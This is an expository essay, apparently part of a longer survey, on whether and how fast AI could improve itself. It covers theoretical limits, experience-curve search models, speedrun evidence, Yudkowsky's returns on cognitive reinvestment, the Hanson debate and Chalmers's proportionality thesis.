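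- A gate can be right about a limited set. Blanchard and colleagues settled whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts, although no program can do this for all machines.
- A gate can accept only updates that come with a valid proof, like the Gödel machine. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many good ones.
- A gate can use a time limit. If a program is good when it outputs 1 within a million steps, the gate runs each proposal for a million steps and looks. Moser and colleagues prove that this works for any finite list of proposals.

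A time limit can let a program lose abilities even if nobody tries to cheat. Suppose a program solves ten tasks, all too slowly to count under the limit, so it scores 0. An update makes it solve one task quickly but lose the ability to solve another. The score rises to 1, so the gate accepts the update. After five such updates the program scores 5, but it solves five tasks instead of ten. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a larger limit, which would expose the loss.

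They also point out that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because people aren't modelled as programs here. This doesn't show that people would do better. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about general intelligence. An agent can improve on tasks it has observed, but no general procedure lets it certify that it will do well on those it hasn't.

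Rice's theorem therefore rules out a universal method for predicting which changes will be improvements, which is one version of the philosophers' stone, but it doesn't rule out improvement itself. A forecaster can manage without such a method. The team can record that about half of its 20 changes help, and how much each one adds, without knowing in advance which ones will.

### The bootstrap fallacy

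Some objections are based on experience rather than theorems. Researchers have tried to build self-improving programs since the 1950s, and the programs have repeatedly stalled at a low level. Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that many researchers concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy".

J. Storrs Hall's main examples are AM and Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed in the 1970s and 1980s. AM looked for interesting mathematical concepts, and Eurisko could also revise the rules of thumb that guided its search. Both began well and then stalled. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives a simpler example. If a program that speeds up other programs processes its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time, 3% faster the second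 and soon no faster at all. The program now runs faster, but it still has only the same optimisations, which it has already applied.

Hall first gives the case for the fallacy, which is that no known animal improves itself without limit and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. But Hall thinks that if searches always stalled, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life, so something must have kept the search manageable as complexity grew. Chaitin's N² theorem supports this point in a simplified model, because it proves that a search building on its earlier results can avoid exponential growth, at least with an oracle.

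Hall's strongest counterexample is the scientific community. A single scientist has a limited memory and lifespan and may get stuck in a wrong way of thinking, but science as a whole seems to have no upper limit. Anyone who can build a machine as capable as a scientist can build a community of such machines. Hall concludes that unlimited improvement is possible but that take-off would be slower than many expect, because take-off requires many machines at the level of research scientists, not one machine at the level of an average person.

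Science is a good counterexample to the claim that self-improvement is impossible, but it is less useful for forecasting speed. It has grown by adding people, instruments and observations, so its record doesn't show how fast a fixed community could improve itself. Past failures can also be a weak guide, as Hall's own forecast shows. He expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming, now one of the most successful parts of AI, was then one of the least developed.

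The bootstrap fallacy therefore doesn't rule out self-improvement or make it impossible to predict. However, the earlier failures show that a self-improvement loop can start and then stop, so forecasting a particular loop requires evidence about that loop.

### Yampolskiy's limits

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected many more objections in his 2015 paper. Some concern physics. Any computer needs matter and energy, and the speed of light limits how fast its parts can communicate, so computing power cannot grow forever. But Yampolskiy agrees that we are probably very far below these limits, and that a system could seem superintelligent to us long before it reached them. Like Carnot's principle for heat engines, these limits give forecasters a useful ceiling, but it is too high to help with the next few decades.

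He also offers a short proof that intentional RSI is impossible. Suppose that a program cannot solve some problem. If it could rewrite itself into one that could, the rewriting would be part of a solution, so the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument works only if "cannot solve" means "could never solve, given unlimited time and no outside help". Suppose a program has to answer each question within a minute and fails on the hard ones. It then spends a year rewriting itself, and afterwards it can answer those within a minute too. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the year of rewriting was not part of any one-minute answer. A program can also learn from experiments whose results it could not have calculated. So the proof doesn't rule out the kind of improvement forecasters have in mind.

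Several of Yampolskiy's other objections are open to measurement:

- Changes usually involve trade-offs. If one program is better at chess and another at poker, it isn't clear which is more intelligent. Without an agreed scale there is no rate to predict, but a team can choose a scale, such as programming problems solved for a given computing bill.
- Errors too small for any test to detect may build up over generations until the system breaks down. This could stop a loop, and how soon depends on how many errors the tests miss.
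- Chalmers's "correlation obstacle" is the possibility that none of the abilities we can increase goes together with the ability to design better software. This would prevent an intelligence explosion, though not ordinary progress.

Yampolskiy's list also includes Löb's theorem, which obstructs machines that rely on proofs but not those that rely on tests. Elsewhere he notes that for some formal problems, having the solution to one case doesn't make a slightly different case any easier to solve. Such results, like those on NP-completeness, concern the worst case, so they don't show that last year's best training recipe is no help in finding this year's.

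### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known "no free lunch" theorems in 1997. They showed that all search methods that never try the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with equal weight on each.

Suppose a team has three recipes, each of which either works or doesn't. There are eight (2³) possible combinations of results. If all eight are equally likely, the first recipe the team tries works in four of them, the second is the first success in two, and the third is the first success in one. In the remaining combination, nothing works. These counts stay the same whatever order the team tries the recipes in, even if it chooses each one based on earlier results, because those results carry no information about the untried recipes.

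Yampolskiy takes the theorems to mean that a search through all possible minds is hopeless, since we have no information to narrow it down. Hall discusses a related argument from "inductive bias", the assumptions a learner makes before it sees any data. According to this argument, strong assumptions make learning fast but narrow, so a useful learner can't be general. Hall replies that a community can try many biases and keep whichever fits the part of the world it is studying.

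Both arguments rule out a method that works best without any assumptions about the problem, which was also part of the hope for a general theory of design. But real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible ones. If a cleaner mix of training text helps a small model, for example, it probably helps a slightly larger one, which is why the team's trial runs are worth the money. The theorems therefore do not block improvement in our world, but any forecast of how fast a designer will improve must assume something about the problems ahead.

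### Legg's strong predictors

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked whether a simple program could be a powerful general predictor. He considered programs that read an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and predict the next digit. A program has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

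Every predictor fails on some sequence, which can be built by repeatedly running the predictor and writing down the opposite of its guess. The program that generates this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a simple predictor always fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Legg also proves that such predictors exist, with a complexity only slightly above n.

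Past a certain complexity n, a formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search the system's proofs until it found one of this kind, and output the predictor. The search program needs little more than the number n, which takes about log₂n bits. But the predictor has a complexity of about n, so no program that short can output it. Legg estimates that for reasonable formal systems the limit is around n = 1,000.

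A thousand bits is very little compared with the trillions in a modern language model's file. The first result is therefore not much of a problem, since nobody now expects a powerful predictor to be short. The second is a bigger problem for Schmidhuber's approach, because a machine that had to prove a better predictor was strong in this sense before adopting it would soon have to stop improving.

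The sequences that cause this problem take an enormous amount of computation to produce, however. Legg shows that a single short predictor can learn any sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. For a sequence outside this class, the 100th digit could take more than 10³⁰ steps, or about 40,000 years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. Few things that people want to predict are likely to be this hard to compute. The short predictor is also impractical, because it runs a vast number of programs before each guess. Legg suggests limiting the computational resources of both the predictor and the sequence, and studying how quickly predictors learn, but warns that this is a much harder problem.

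Legg's result does limit improvement when combined with Mahoney's. Legg proved that a program's strength as a general predictor can't exceed its complexity by more than a constant, and Mahoney's limit keeps that complexity almost fixed. So a program sealed off from the world could hardly widen the range of sequences it can learn. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes Hector Zenil's similar argument that language models trained on their own output cannot improve without limit unless they keep receiving outside information or construct symbolic models. AI laboratories are not sealed off in this way, because they collect new data and run experiments.

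For systems that receive outside information, Legg's theorems rule out certain proofs of strength, but they do not rule out improvement or predictions based on measurement. Legg concludes that beyond some level of generality, prediction algorithms must be developed mainly by experiment.

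## Search models of how technologies get cheaper

Engineers have long improved aircraft, solar panels and transistors by experiment, and their cost records show a regular pattern. Researchers can partly explain this pattern by modelling design as a search. Their models give a rate of improvement for real technologies and relate that rate to how the parts of a design depend on each other.

### The experience curve

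In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that whenever a factory's total output of an aircraft doubled, the labour needed for each one fell by the same fraction. Later researchers found the same pattern in many industries and called it the experience curve. If c₁ is the cost of the first unit, the cost after y units is

c = c₁ × y^(−α),

where a larger α means faster improvement. Each doubling of output multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), which engineers call the progress ratio. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 0.8 as a typical value. If the 100th aircraft costs $1 million, the 200th then costs $800,000 and the 400th $640,000. The price of solar panels has also fallen by about 20% for each doubling of total shipments.

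Wright studied factories that kept building the same aircraft, as Basnet and Magee (2016) point out in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*. Forecasters who apply his curve to a series of new designs are extending it.

We also can't tell from the curve what causes the improvement. Suppose output doubles every two years and the cost falls by 20% with each doubling. The cost then also falls by 20% every two years, so the data fit both experience and the passage of time as explanations. This matters for take-off because a thousand times as many AI researchers would speed up improvement if effort drives it, but might speed it up very little if it depends on slow advances elsewhere in science.

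### Random search

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, argued that existing theories of the curve either did not fit the data or assumed what they set out to explain. His own theory requires only that workers try methods at random from a fixed set and keep a new one only if it is cheaper.

Suppose the costs of the methods for a task are spread evenly between $0 and $1. After t random tries, the cheapest method found so far costs 1/(1 + t) dollars on average, which is 10 cents after 9 tries, 5 cents after 19 and 1 cent after 99. Each success halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer. At 10 cents, one try in ten finds a cheaper method, and at 5 cents, one in twenty does. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many tries as the last, which produces a power law like Wright's. Muth's theory also fits the slow start, irregular gains and eventual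 end of progress that manufacturers observe.

Making most products involves many tasks that affect each other. *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues, 2000) describes a technology as a recipe, a complete account of the engineering process. A furniture maker's recipe might include cutting, gluing and varnishing. A new glue could make gluing cheaper but varnishing more expensive, so the maker has to consider both effects together. Auerswald and colleagues simulated such a workshop and obtained experience curves that match real ones "for correctly chosen values" of the model's settings. The simulation shows that interacting steps are compatible with the experience curve, but a model with several adjustable settings can match many curves.

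### Clusters of components

McNerney and colleagues simplified the recipe model enough to derive the curve mathematically. Their design has n components, which can be parts of a product or steps in a process, and its total cost is the sum of the components' costs. Changing one component affects the costs of d components, including that one. Each attempt at improvement goes as follows.

1. Pick a component at random.
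2. Find the cluster of d components that a change to it affects.
3. Draw a new cost for each of them at random.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than the cluster's present cost. Otherwise keep the old ones.

The number γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to make a single component cheaper. The chance that a randomly drawn cost is below some small amount c is proportional to c^γ. If γ is 1, costs near zero are as common as any others, and a draw has a 1 in 10 chance of falling below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If γ is 2, the chance is about 1 in 100.

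The chance of success falls steeply as clusters get larger. With γ = 1, a single new cost is below C with probability C. Two new costs add up to less than C with probability C²/2, the area of a triangle in the corner of a square. For three costs the probability is C³/6, the volume of the corresponding corner of a cube. If a cluster of three costs 0.3 in total, about one attempt in 222 succeeds. Halving the cost to 0.15 makes success eight times rarer, about one attempt in 1,778.

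In general, the chance of success is proportional to C^(γd). A success lowers the cluster's cost by an average fraction that doesn't depend on C, so the expected saving per attempt is proportional to C^(γd) × C. For the whole design, after t attempts,

dc/dt ≈ −K × c^(γd + 1),

where K is a constant. When t is large, the solution is a power law:

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd)).

The number of components affects K and the length of the slow start, but not the exponent. A design with 1,000 components eventually improves by the same percentage per doubling as one with ten, if each change affects the same number of components in both.

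With γ = 1, the results are as follows.

| Components each change affects (d) | Cost reduction from doubling the attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 29% | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many |
| 5 | 13% | 32 times as many |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times as many |

Suh's independence axiom roughly corresponds to d = 1. In the model, a design with independent parts is also easier to keep improving, which is another reason to follow the axiom.

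### The component that sets the pace

In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect none. A component can get cheaper when designers change it directly or when they change something else that affects it. How quickly it gets cheaper depends on the easiest of these routes, the one that changes the smallest cluster of components. The component with the most connections therefore does not necessarily determine how fast the whole design gets cheaper.

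Suppose a torch has a battery, a bulb and a casing. Changing the battery affects only the battery, changing the bulb affects the bulb and the battery, and changing the casing affects all three. The battery's smallest cluster therefore has one component and the bulb's has two. The casing gets cheaper only when designers change it, so its smallest cluster has three. In the long run the casing makes up most of the total cost, and each doubling of the number of attempts cuts that cost by 21%.

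If the designers add a clip that affects only itself and the casing, changing the casing still affects three components, but the casing can now get cheaper through changes to the clip, a cluster of two. No component then has to rely on a cluster larger than two, so the long-run reduction rises to 29%. McNerney and colleagues find the size of the smallest cluster for each component, and call the largest of these sizes the design complexity, d*, which sets the pace. In all the cases they studied, the exponent 1/(γd*) correctly predicted the average long-run rate.

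The pattern of connections also determines how smooth progress is. McNerney and colleagues simulated one seven-component design in which four components were equally slow to improve. Its total cost fell fairly steadily because gains in the four averaged out. In another design, one component was much slower to improve than the rest, so the total cost hardly moved for long periods and then dropped sharply when an attempt to improve that component succeeded. A forecaster who watched the second design during a quiet period might wrongly conclude that progress had ended.

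### Comparison with real technologies

The model gives the typical progress ratio of about 80% when γd is 3. This is weak support, since d = 3 with γ = 1 produces the same curve as d = 1 with γ = 3. Testing the theory requires measuring d separately. Engineers already record which components affect which in a table called a design structure matrix, and McNerney and colleagues suggested comparing such tables with cost histories, but did not do so themselves. They also warned that γ is hard to measure and that output is only a proxy for the number of attempts. Jessika Trancik, who helped to develop the model, told MIT News that it was most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different complexity, such as two kinds of solar cell. γ should be about the same for both.

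A power law can also arise without any search for better designs. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, models a learner that masters each situation by encountering it. The remaining errors shrink exponentially if all situations are equally common, but as a power law if a few are common and many are rare, because the learner keeps meeting rare situations for the first time. Novikov concludes that a learner's internal structure can't be inferred from the shape of its curve. Similarly, a workshop's costs could fall because its designs have improved or because its workers have already met most of the usual problems.

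Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, made the first empirical test of the effect of interactions. They had annual improvement rates for 27 technologies, ranging from 3% to 65%, but could find a design structure matrix for only one of them, so they used patents instead. For each technology they took about 100 of the most cited patents and counted six words or word stems, such as "prevent", "overcome" and "undesir-", that often indicate that one part of a design causes problems for another. Aircraft patents had the most of these words and CT scanner patents the fewest.

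Technologies with fewer such words tended to improve faster, as the theory predicts. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the count accounts for about 31% of the variation. In 20 random subsets of 14 technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. The word count is a crude measure of interactions, and the result doesn't establish that interactions cause slow improvement. High-power machines have more interactions than information devices, but they also differ in many other ways. The test supports the predicted direction of the effect but gives little evidence about the exponent.

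### A growing stock of ideas

In these models the stock of possibilities is fixed, so progress slows. But many technologies have improved by a steady percentage each year for decades. Basnet and Magee's 2016 model explains this by letting ideas combine to produce new ideas. In one simulation they started with 10 ideas and gave each attempted combination a 25% chance of working. With one attempt per period for every two ideas, the number of ideas grew by about 12% per period.

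Designers then try to fit the new ideas into their products, and McNerney and colleagues' result gives the number that succeed. If the stock of ideas grows at rate K, performance grows at a rate proportional to K/d. Other things being equal, a technology with d = 3 improves a third as fast as one with d = 1, but both improve exponentially. The steady rate comes from the assumption that the chance of a successful combination never falls.

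*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) reaches a similar result in a model of the whole economy. N ingredients can be combined into 2ᴺ possible recipes. Suppose the quality of each recipe is a random draw from a distribution in which excellent results are exponentially rare. The quality of the best of M recipes then grows only as the logarithm of M. But the logarithm of 2ᴺ is proportional to N, so doubling the number of ingredients doubles the quality of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the quality of the best recipe.

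Finding that best recipe is the hard part. Jones's theorem describes the best of all the draws, so a language-model team that can run only a few thousand trials would need some way to identify promising combinations without testing them.

### Training recipes

The model assumes that designers know the components and which ones interact, and can measure cost. A training recipe partly meets these conditions, because the team can measure the computing needed to reach a given score. But new recipes often add or remove components, and nobody has measured d for a training recipe. If a recipe had 20 components that each affected all the others, and γ were 1, halving the computing needed would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many attempts.

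Real progress has been far quicker than this. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware in the shortest time. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the record fell from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, more than four halvings. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that this took about 1,650 hours of work. The contestants also borrowed techniques that had taken other people much longer to develop. Either training recipes are much less tangled than in the example, or the contestants searched more effectively than at random.

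In the search model, each further 1% improvement takes 2^(γd) times as much effort after the speed has doubled, which is twice as much if γd is 1 and eight times as much if it is 3. But METR found that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work throughout the record's fall from three minutes to one and a half. Two leading contestants said that their tools and intuition had improved but the remaining ideas were harder to find, and that the two effects roughly cancelled. Some of their records also drew on newly published research, so the stock of ideas was growing too.

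The estimate is rough because it relies on the memories of two people and on an AI model's guesses about how long each change took. Those guesses agreed poorly with the contestants' reports. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range. Earlier in the contest, a 1% improvement cost about $200 of labour, compared with $2,500 later, because contestants were still importing well-known techniques.

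A good fit to a power law is also less informative than it looks, because the best score so far can only go up, and in most long searches it goes up more and more slowly. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), two AI models chose over 10,000 experiments on software that detects collisions in dashcam video. In the 3,003 experiments after the last major bug fix, the best score so far fitted a power law with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. When Li shuffled the order of the same results, the average R² was still 0.81. Li's scores should be read with some caution, since Li built the search system and the paper gives the best score as 0.92 in one place and 0.99 in another.

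### A searcher that improves

The searcher in these models never gets better at searching. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer "should be able to do better". They also note that γ depends partly on how effective inventors are, so a better designer might have a lower γ and a steeper curve.

A single improvement in the searcher may speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose γd is 3 and a new designer can correctly reject 19 of every 20 proposals without a trial. This is equivalent to making 20 times as many attempts, which reduces the cost to about 37% of what it would otherwise have been. After that, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by 21%, as before. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) describes a similar pattern for AI agents, in which each generation of models quickly finds the improvements within its reach and then runs into diminishing returns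 until a stronger generation arrives.

Some evidence suggests that searchers differ in which improvements they can find, as well as in how fast they find them. In *AutoScientists* (2026), AI agents that organised themselves into teams needed 34 experiments to improve the training of a small language model to a certain score, while a single agent needed 65. When both then started from a better recipe that the teams had found, the single agent made no progress in 100 experiments. It never proposed the change that gave the teams their next improvement. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite its own search policy.

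For RSI, the more important case is one in which each improvement helps with the next. McNerney and colleagues don't consider it, but their equation can be extended. Suppose the technology is AI training itself, and halving its cost lets the team make twice as many attempts a month. The number of attempts per month is then proportional to 1/c, and the equation becomes

dc/dt ≈ −K × c^(γd),

where t now measures time. If γd is 3, the cost falls as 1/√t, which is faster than without the feedback but still slows down. If γd is 1, the cost falls by a constant percentage each month. If γd is less than 1, it reaches zero in a finite time, much as Solomonoff's model reaches infinity. In terms of efficiency, X = 1/c, this is the equation dX/dt = gX^φ that Sandberg discusses, with φ = 2 − γd.

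In this simple version, an intelligence explosion therefore requires γd to be below 1. Since d is at least 1, γ must also be below 1, which means very cheap ways of doing a task must be more common than they would be if costs were evenly spread. The typical progress ratio in manufacturing corresponds to a γd of about 3, well above this threshold. But that figure comes from factories. Economists who study AI research estimate the equivalent of 1/(γd) directly, as the returns to research.

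The speedrun figures suggest the opposite. If a 1% improvement always takes the same effort, γd is effectively zero, and the equation with feedback gives an explosion. But the feedback assumes that cheaper training runs lead to proportionally more attempts, and one contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". METR also gave AI agents up to $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 record. The best model, since replaced by newer ones, made training about 1.5% faster, roughly as much as one or two human contributions, and the returns to further spending fell quickly.

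## Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment

The search models describe factories, where the product does not help to design its successor. In 2013 Yudkowsky considered the case where it does, and asked how much ability an AI gains by spending a given amount of thinking on improving itself, and how much more it gains by reinvesting that ability. He called the subject "intelligence explosion microeconomics", because microeconomics studies how people and firms invest resources to get more of them.

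People had mostly argued by analogy, for example that AI would follow the trend in computer chips or resemble the invention of farming. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down a curve showing how much improvement a given amount of work produces, and to say which facts about the past rule out the other curves.

### The Chicago pile

Yudkowsky's illustration is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in a rackets court at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons. Some of these split other atoms, while the rest escape or are absorbed by the bricks. The multiplier k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is 0.5, a burst of 1,000 neutrons leads to 500, then 250, and dies out after about 2,000 neutrons in all. If k is above 1, each round is larger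 than the last.

Uranium also releases a few neutrons spontaneously, so the neutron level in a pile with k below 1 settles at a steady value. That value is ten times the spontaneous supply if k is 0.9, and a hundred times if k is 0.99.

Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. On 2 December, with the 57th layer in place, his team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

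The climb was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. For the prompt neutrons alone, which emerge at once, k was 0.9946, so the reaction had to wait for the late ones. If that figure had been 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could keep it below 1 because he understood uranium atoms. Someone who had only watched the count level off after each pull would have had no warning that it could grow so fast.

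Yudkowsky says we have no comparable understanding of the algorithms behind thinking. We don't know how hard it is to improve a general AI by adding hardware or changing its software, so we can't calculate which change will start recursive self-improvement. He hopes only to learn whether k for a self-improving AI is below 1, slightly above 1 or well above 1.

Even an exact value of k would not be enough to determine how fast a system improves, because the speed also depends on how long each round takes. A k of 1.0006 can give a doubling time of two minutes or a tenth of a second. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about investment. A 100-fold return in a year is much worse than a 1.001-fold return every hour, which compounds to about 6,300-fold in a year. In AI, a round might last an hour if the system rewrites a routine, months if it trains a new model, and years if it needs a new chip factory.

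### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky sets out three stances, which he treats as points on a spectrum.

The "intelligence fizzle" has k below 1. Most search spaces are exponentially large, and designers soon use up the easy improvements, so each further gain takes many times as much work as the last. The return on an amount of work w might then be log(w). Using natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work return 6.908. If the AI adds this return to its work and tries again, 1,006.908 units return 6.915. The next round raises the return by less than 0.00001. In this world, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy would.

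The sequence stops so abruptly partly because each round repeats the same 1,000 units of work with a small bonus. Suppose instead that the AI's ability is the logarithm of all the work it has done, and that it does that many units of work an hour. Its ability then never stops growing, but doubling it from 6.9 to 13.8 takes about nine years, and the next doubling takes about four million years. The fizzle therefore doesn't depend on how the reinvestment is counted, as long as the returns are logarithmic.

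In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, although it is full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries. On this view, replacing some of them with machines would speed up growth without changing its character, and no single AI would matter much beside seven billion people. Even so, Robin Hanson, an economist to whom Yudkowsky tentatively attributes the view, has predicted an economy that doubles in between a month and a year, compared with about fifteen years in 2013.

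In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 for rapid rounds of reinvestment, as in a nuclear pile that needs no delayed neutrons to sustain its reaction. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers, but they could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent by rewriting its code or renting more hardware, without waiting for new factories.

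Yudkowsky holds this third stance, and his main evidence for it is human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements in thinking did not become drastically harder to find. Brain size is further evidence. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would have shrunk the brain to save energy. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better "software" seems to have made further "hardware" more valuable.

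This is reasonable evidence against a universal law of logarithmic returns, but it doesn't yield a value of k. Yudkowsky concedes that it provides very little quantitative information, and that a problem's difficulty for evolution almost certainly differs from its difficulty for engineers. Evolution also rewarded survival and reproduction, not skill at designing brains.

He further predicts that a self-improving system without outside help will either stall or break through, with few systems making steady progress in between. Some AI companies now have their own models write most of their code, and progress has been fast but not explosive. This doesn't test his prediction, because people still supply ideas, judgement and money.

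### From stances to curves

Almost every kind of return has a historical example. Chess programs need exponentially more computing for steady gains in rating, while chip makers have achieved exponential gains with slower exponential growth in spending. Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to model AI on any one such example. All of these facts hold at once, so they must describe different parts of a function with several inputs.

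A model of chess performance needs more than one input. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 on a machine that performed 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. A curve based on hardware alone would have predicted a lower rating for the later program. A better model would include the hours programmers had spent on the software, and perhaps their skill.

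Yudkowsky proposes three steps toward a formal analysis.

1. Take one person's stance and translate it into growth curves. State which curves that person thinks history has ruled out, and any further assumptions, such as that a curve has no sudden bends.
2. Combine several stances in a common model. Tabulate which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and which observations cause trouble for each.
3. Build a range of models wide enough to contain something like the truth, give more weight to simpler ones, and use Bayes's rule to adjust the weights to the historical evidence. Then read off the probability of an explosion.

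The first step can already be useful. If someone who holds the fizzle stance claims that steady gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware, they must explain how people became so much more capable than chimpanzees with only four times the brain volume. The obvious answer is that human brains have better algorithms, but anyone who gives it must then add a second curve for algorithms and explain why that curve is also too flat for an explosion.

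Yudkowsky hopes the third step will give rough answers to a few questions, including how steeply ability rises near the human level, whether early growth is smooth or jerky, and whether an AI less capable than people could start the process. An answer to the first would be close to a rate result. He does not expect even this step to produce a timetable, and he doubts that anyone can work out the date. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that computers would one day match the brain's processing power, which he put at 100 trillion operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, earlier than Moravec predicted, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky and his colleague Carl Shulman had median dates 45 years apart, and each still considered the timing very uncertain.

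He also doubts that strong evidence is available on how much an AI project gains from smarter researchers compared with a thousand times as much computing. This limits the programme severely, because k depends partly on how talent trades off against computing.

### Hanson and the outside view

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about these questions since 2008, and the collection of their debate reprints the 2013 paper as its final chapter. Hanson prefers what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting from similar past cases. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's trips in detail. Hanson therefore looks at past jumps in growth, which he associates with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he infers that another jump is likely within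 about a century and would bring a doubling time of a week to a month. He warns that it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms, and wants people to test them first on subjects with plenty of data.

Yudkowsky replies with an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. In the United States, inflation had fallen when unemployment rose and risen when unemployment fell. But when the central bank tried to exploit this pattern, employers and workers changed their expectations and the pattern shifted. Similarly, a trend in technology may hold only while its causes stay the same.

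Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of chips every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, the second doubling would take 9 months and the third 4.5, and all later doublings would happen within 36 months of the start. He doesn't believe this figure, but he thinks it shows which way growth would depart from the old trend.

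Yudkowsky also objects that everyone who takes an outside view chooses a different comparison. Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and an online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true.

Much of the dispute is about how an AI economy would use its computing power. Hanson modelled software copies of human minds, which add workers of a familiar kind. Yudkowsky thinks that larger or faster minds would bring higher returns than more minds, and that better-designed minds would bring higher returns still, since no number of chimpanzees can replace a human researcher. Hanson answered that he had left these factors out to keep the model simple, not because he thought them negligible.

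The evidence is mixed on whether more minds can substitute for better ones. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, which suggests that numbers are a poor substitute for skill. But in the AutoScientists experiments, organised teams of AI agents found improvements that a single agent missed. Neither case shows how many extra minds would match a given gain in ability. Yudkowsky admits that his model makes only vague qualitative predictions, so Hanson is right that it is hard to test. But Hanson's precise doubling times assume that an old pattern will continue after its causes change, and four past jumps can't show that it will.

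### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stated Good's missing premise precisely as the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people score 100 and can build a machine that scores 110. Under the thesis, that machine can build one that scores at least 121, which can build one that scores at least 133.1. After 49 steps, the score exceeds 100 times the human level. The gains are 10, 11 and 12.1 points. Each point gained leads to 1.1 points in the next round, so k is 1.1.

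Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one class of systems, over as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. He also shows that the argument can be made without the word "intelligence", using any capacity for which an increase brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with that capacity. Skill at choosing changes to a training recipe might be one such capacity.

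The argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers notes that if the argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first. The scores 100, 110 and 121 have base-10 logarithms of 2, 2.041 and 2.083. On the logarithmic scale the gains are equal, so k is 1, and the percentage gains shrink, even though the machines are the same. Physicists can count neutrons, but people who discuss k for intelligence must first agree on what to count. Chalmers asks for a measure that fits our intuitive judgements.

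The thesis also includes no timescale. If each of the 49 steps takes two years, together they take 98 years. If each machine is also twice as fast as its parent, the steps take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and all 49 take less than 4 years. Chalmers supports a short timescale with a separate premise, that the machines will run on hardware much faster than brains.

Yudkowsky regards diminishing returns, where each gain is smaller than the last, as perhaps the most serious obstacle to a capacity that amplifies itself. He still thinks such a capacity is plausible, because small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person of the time invented nothing comparable.

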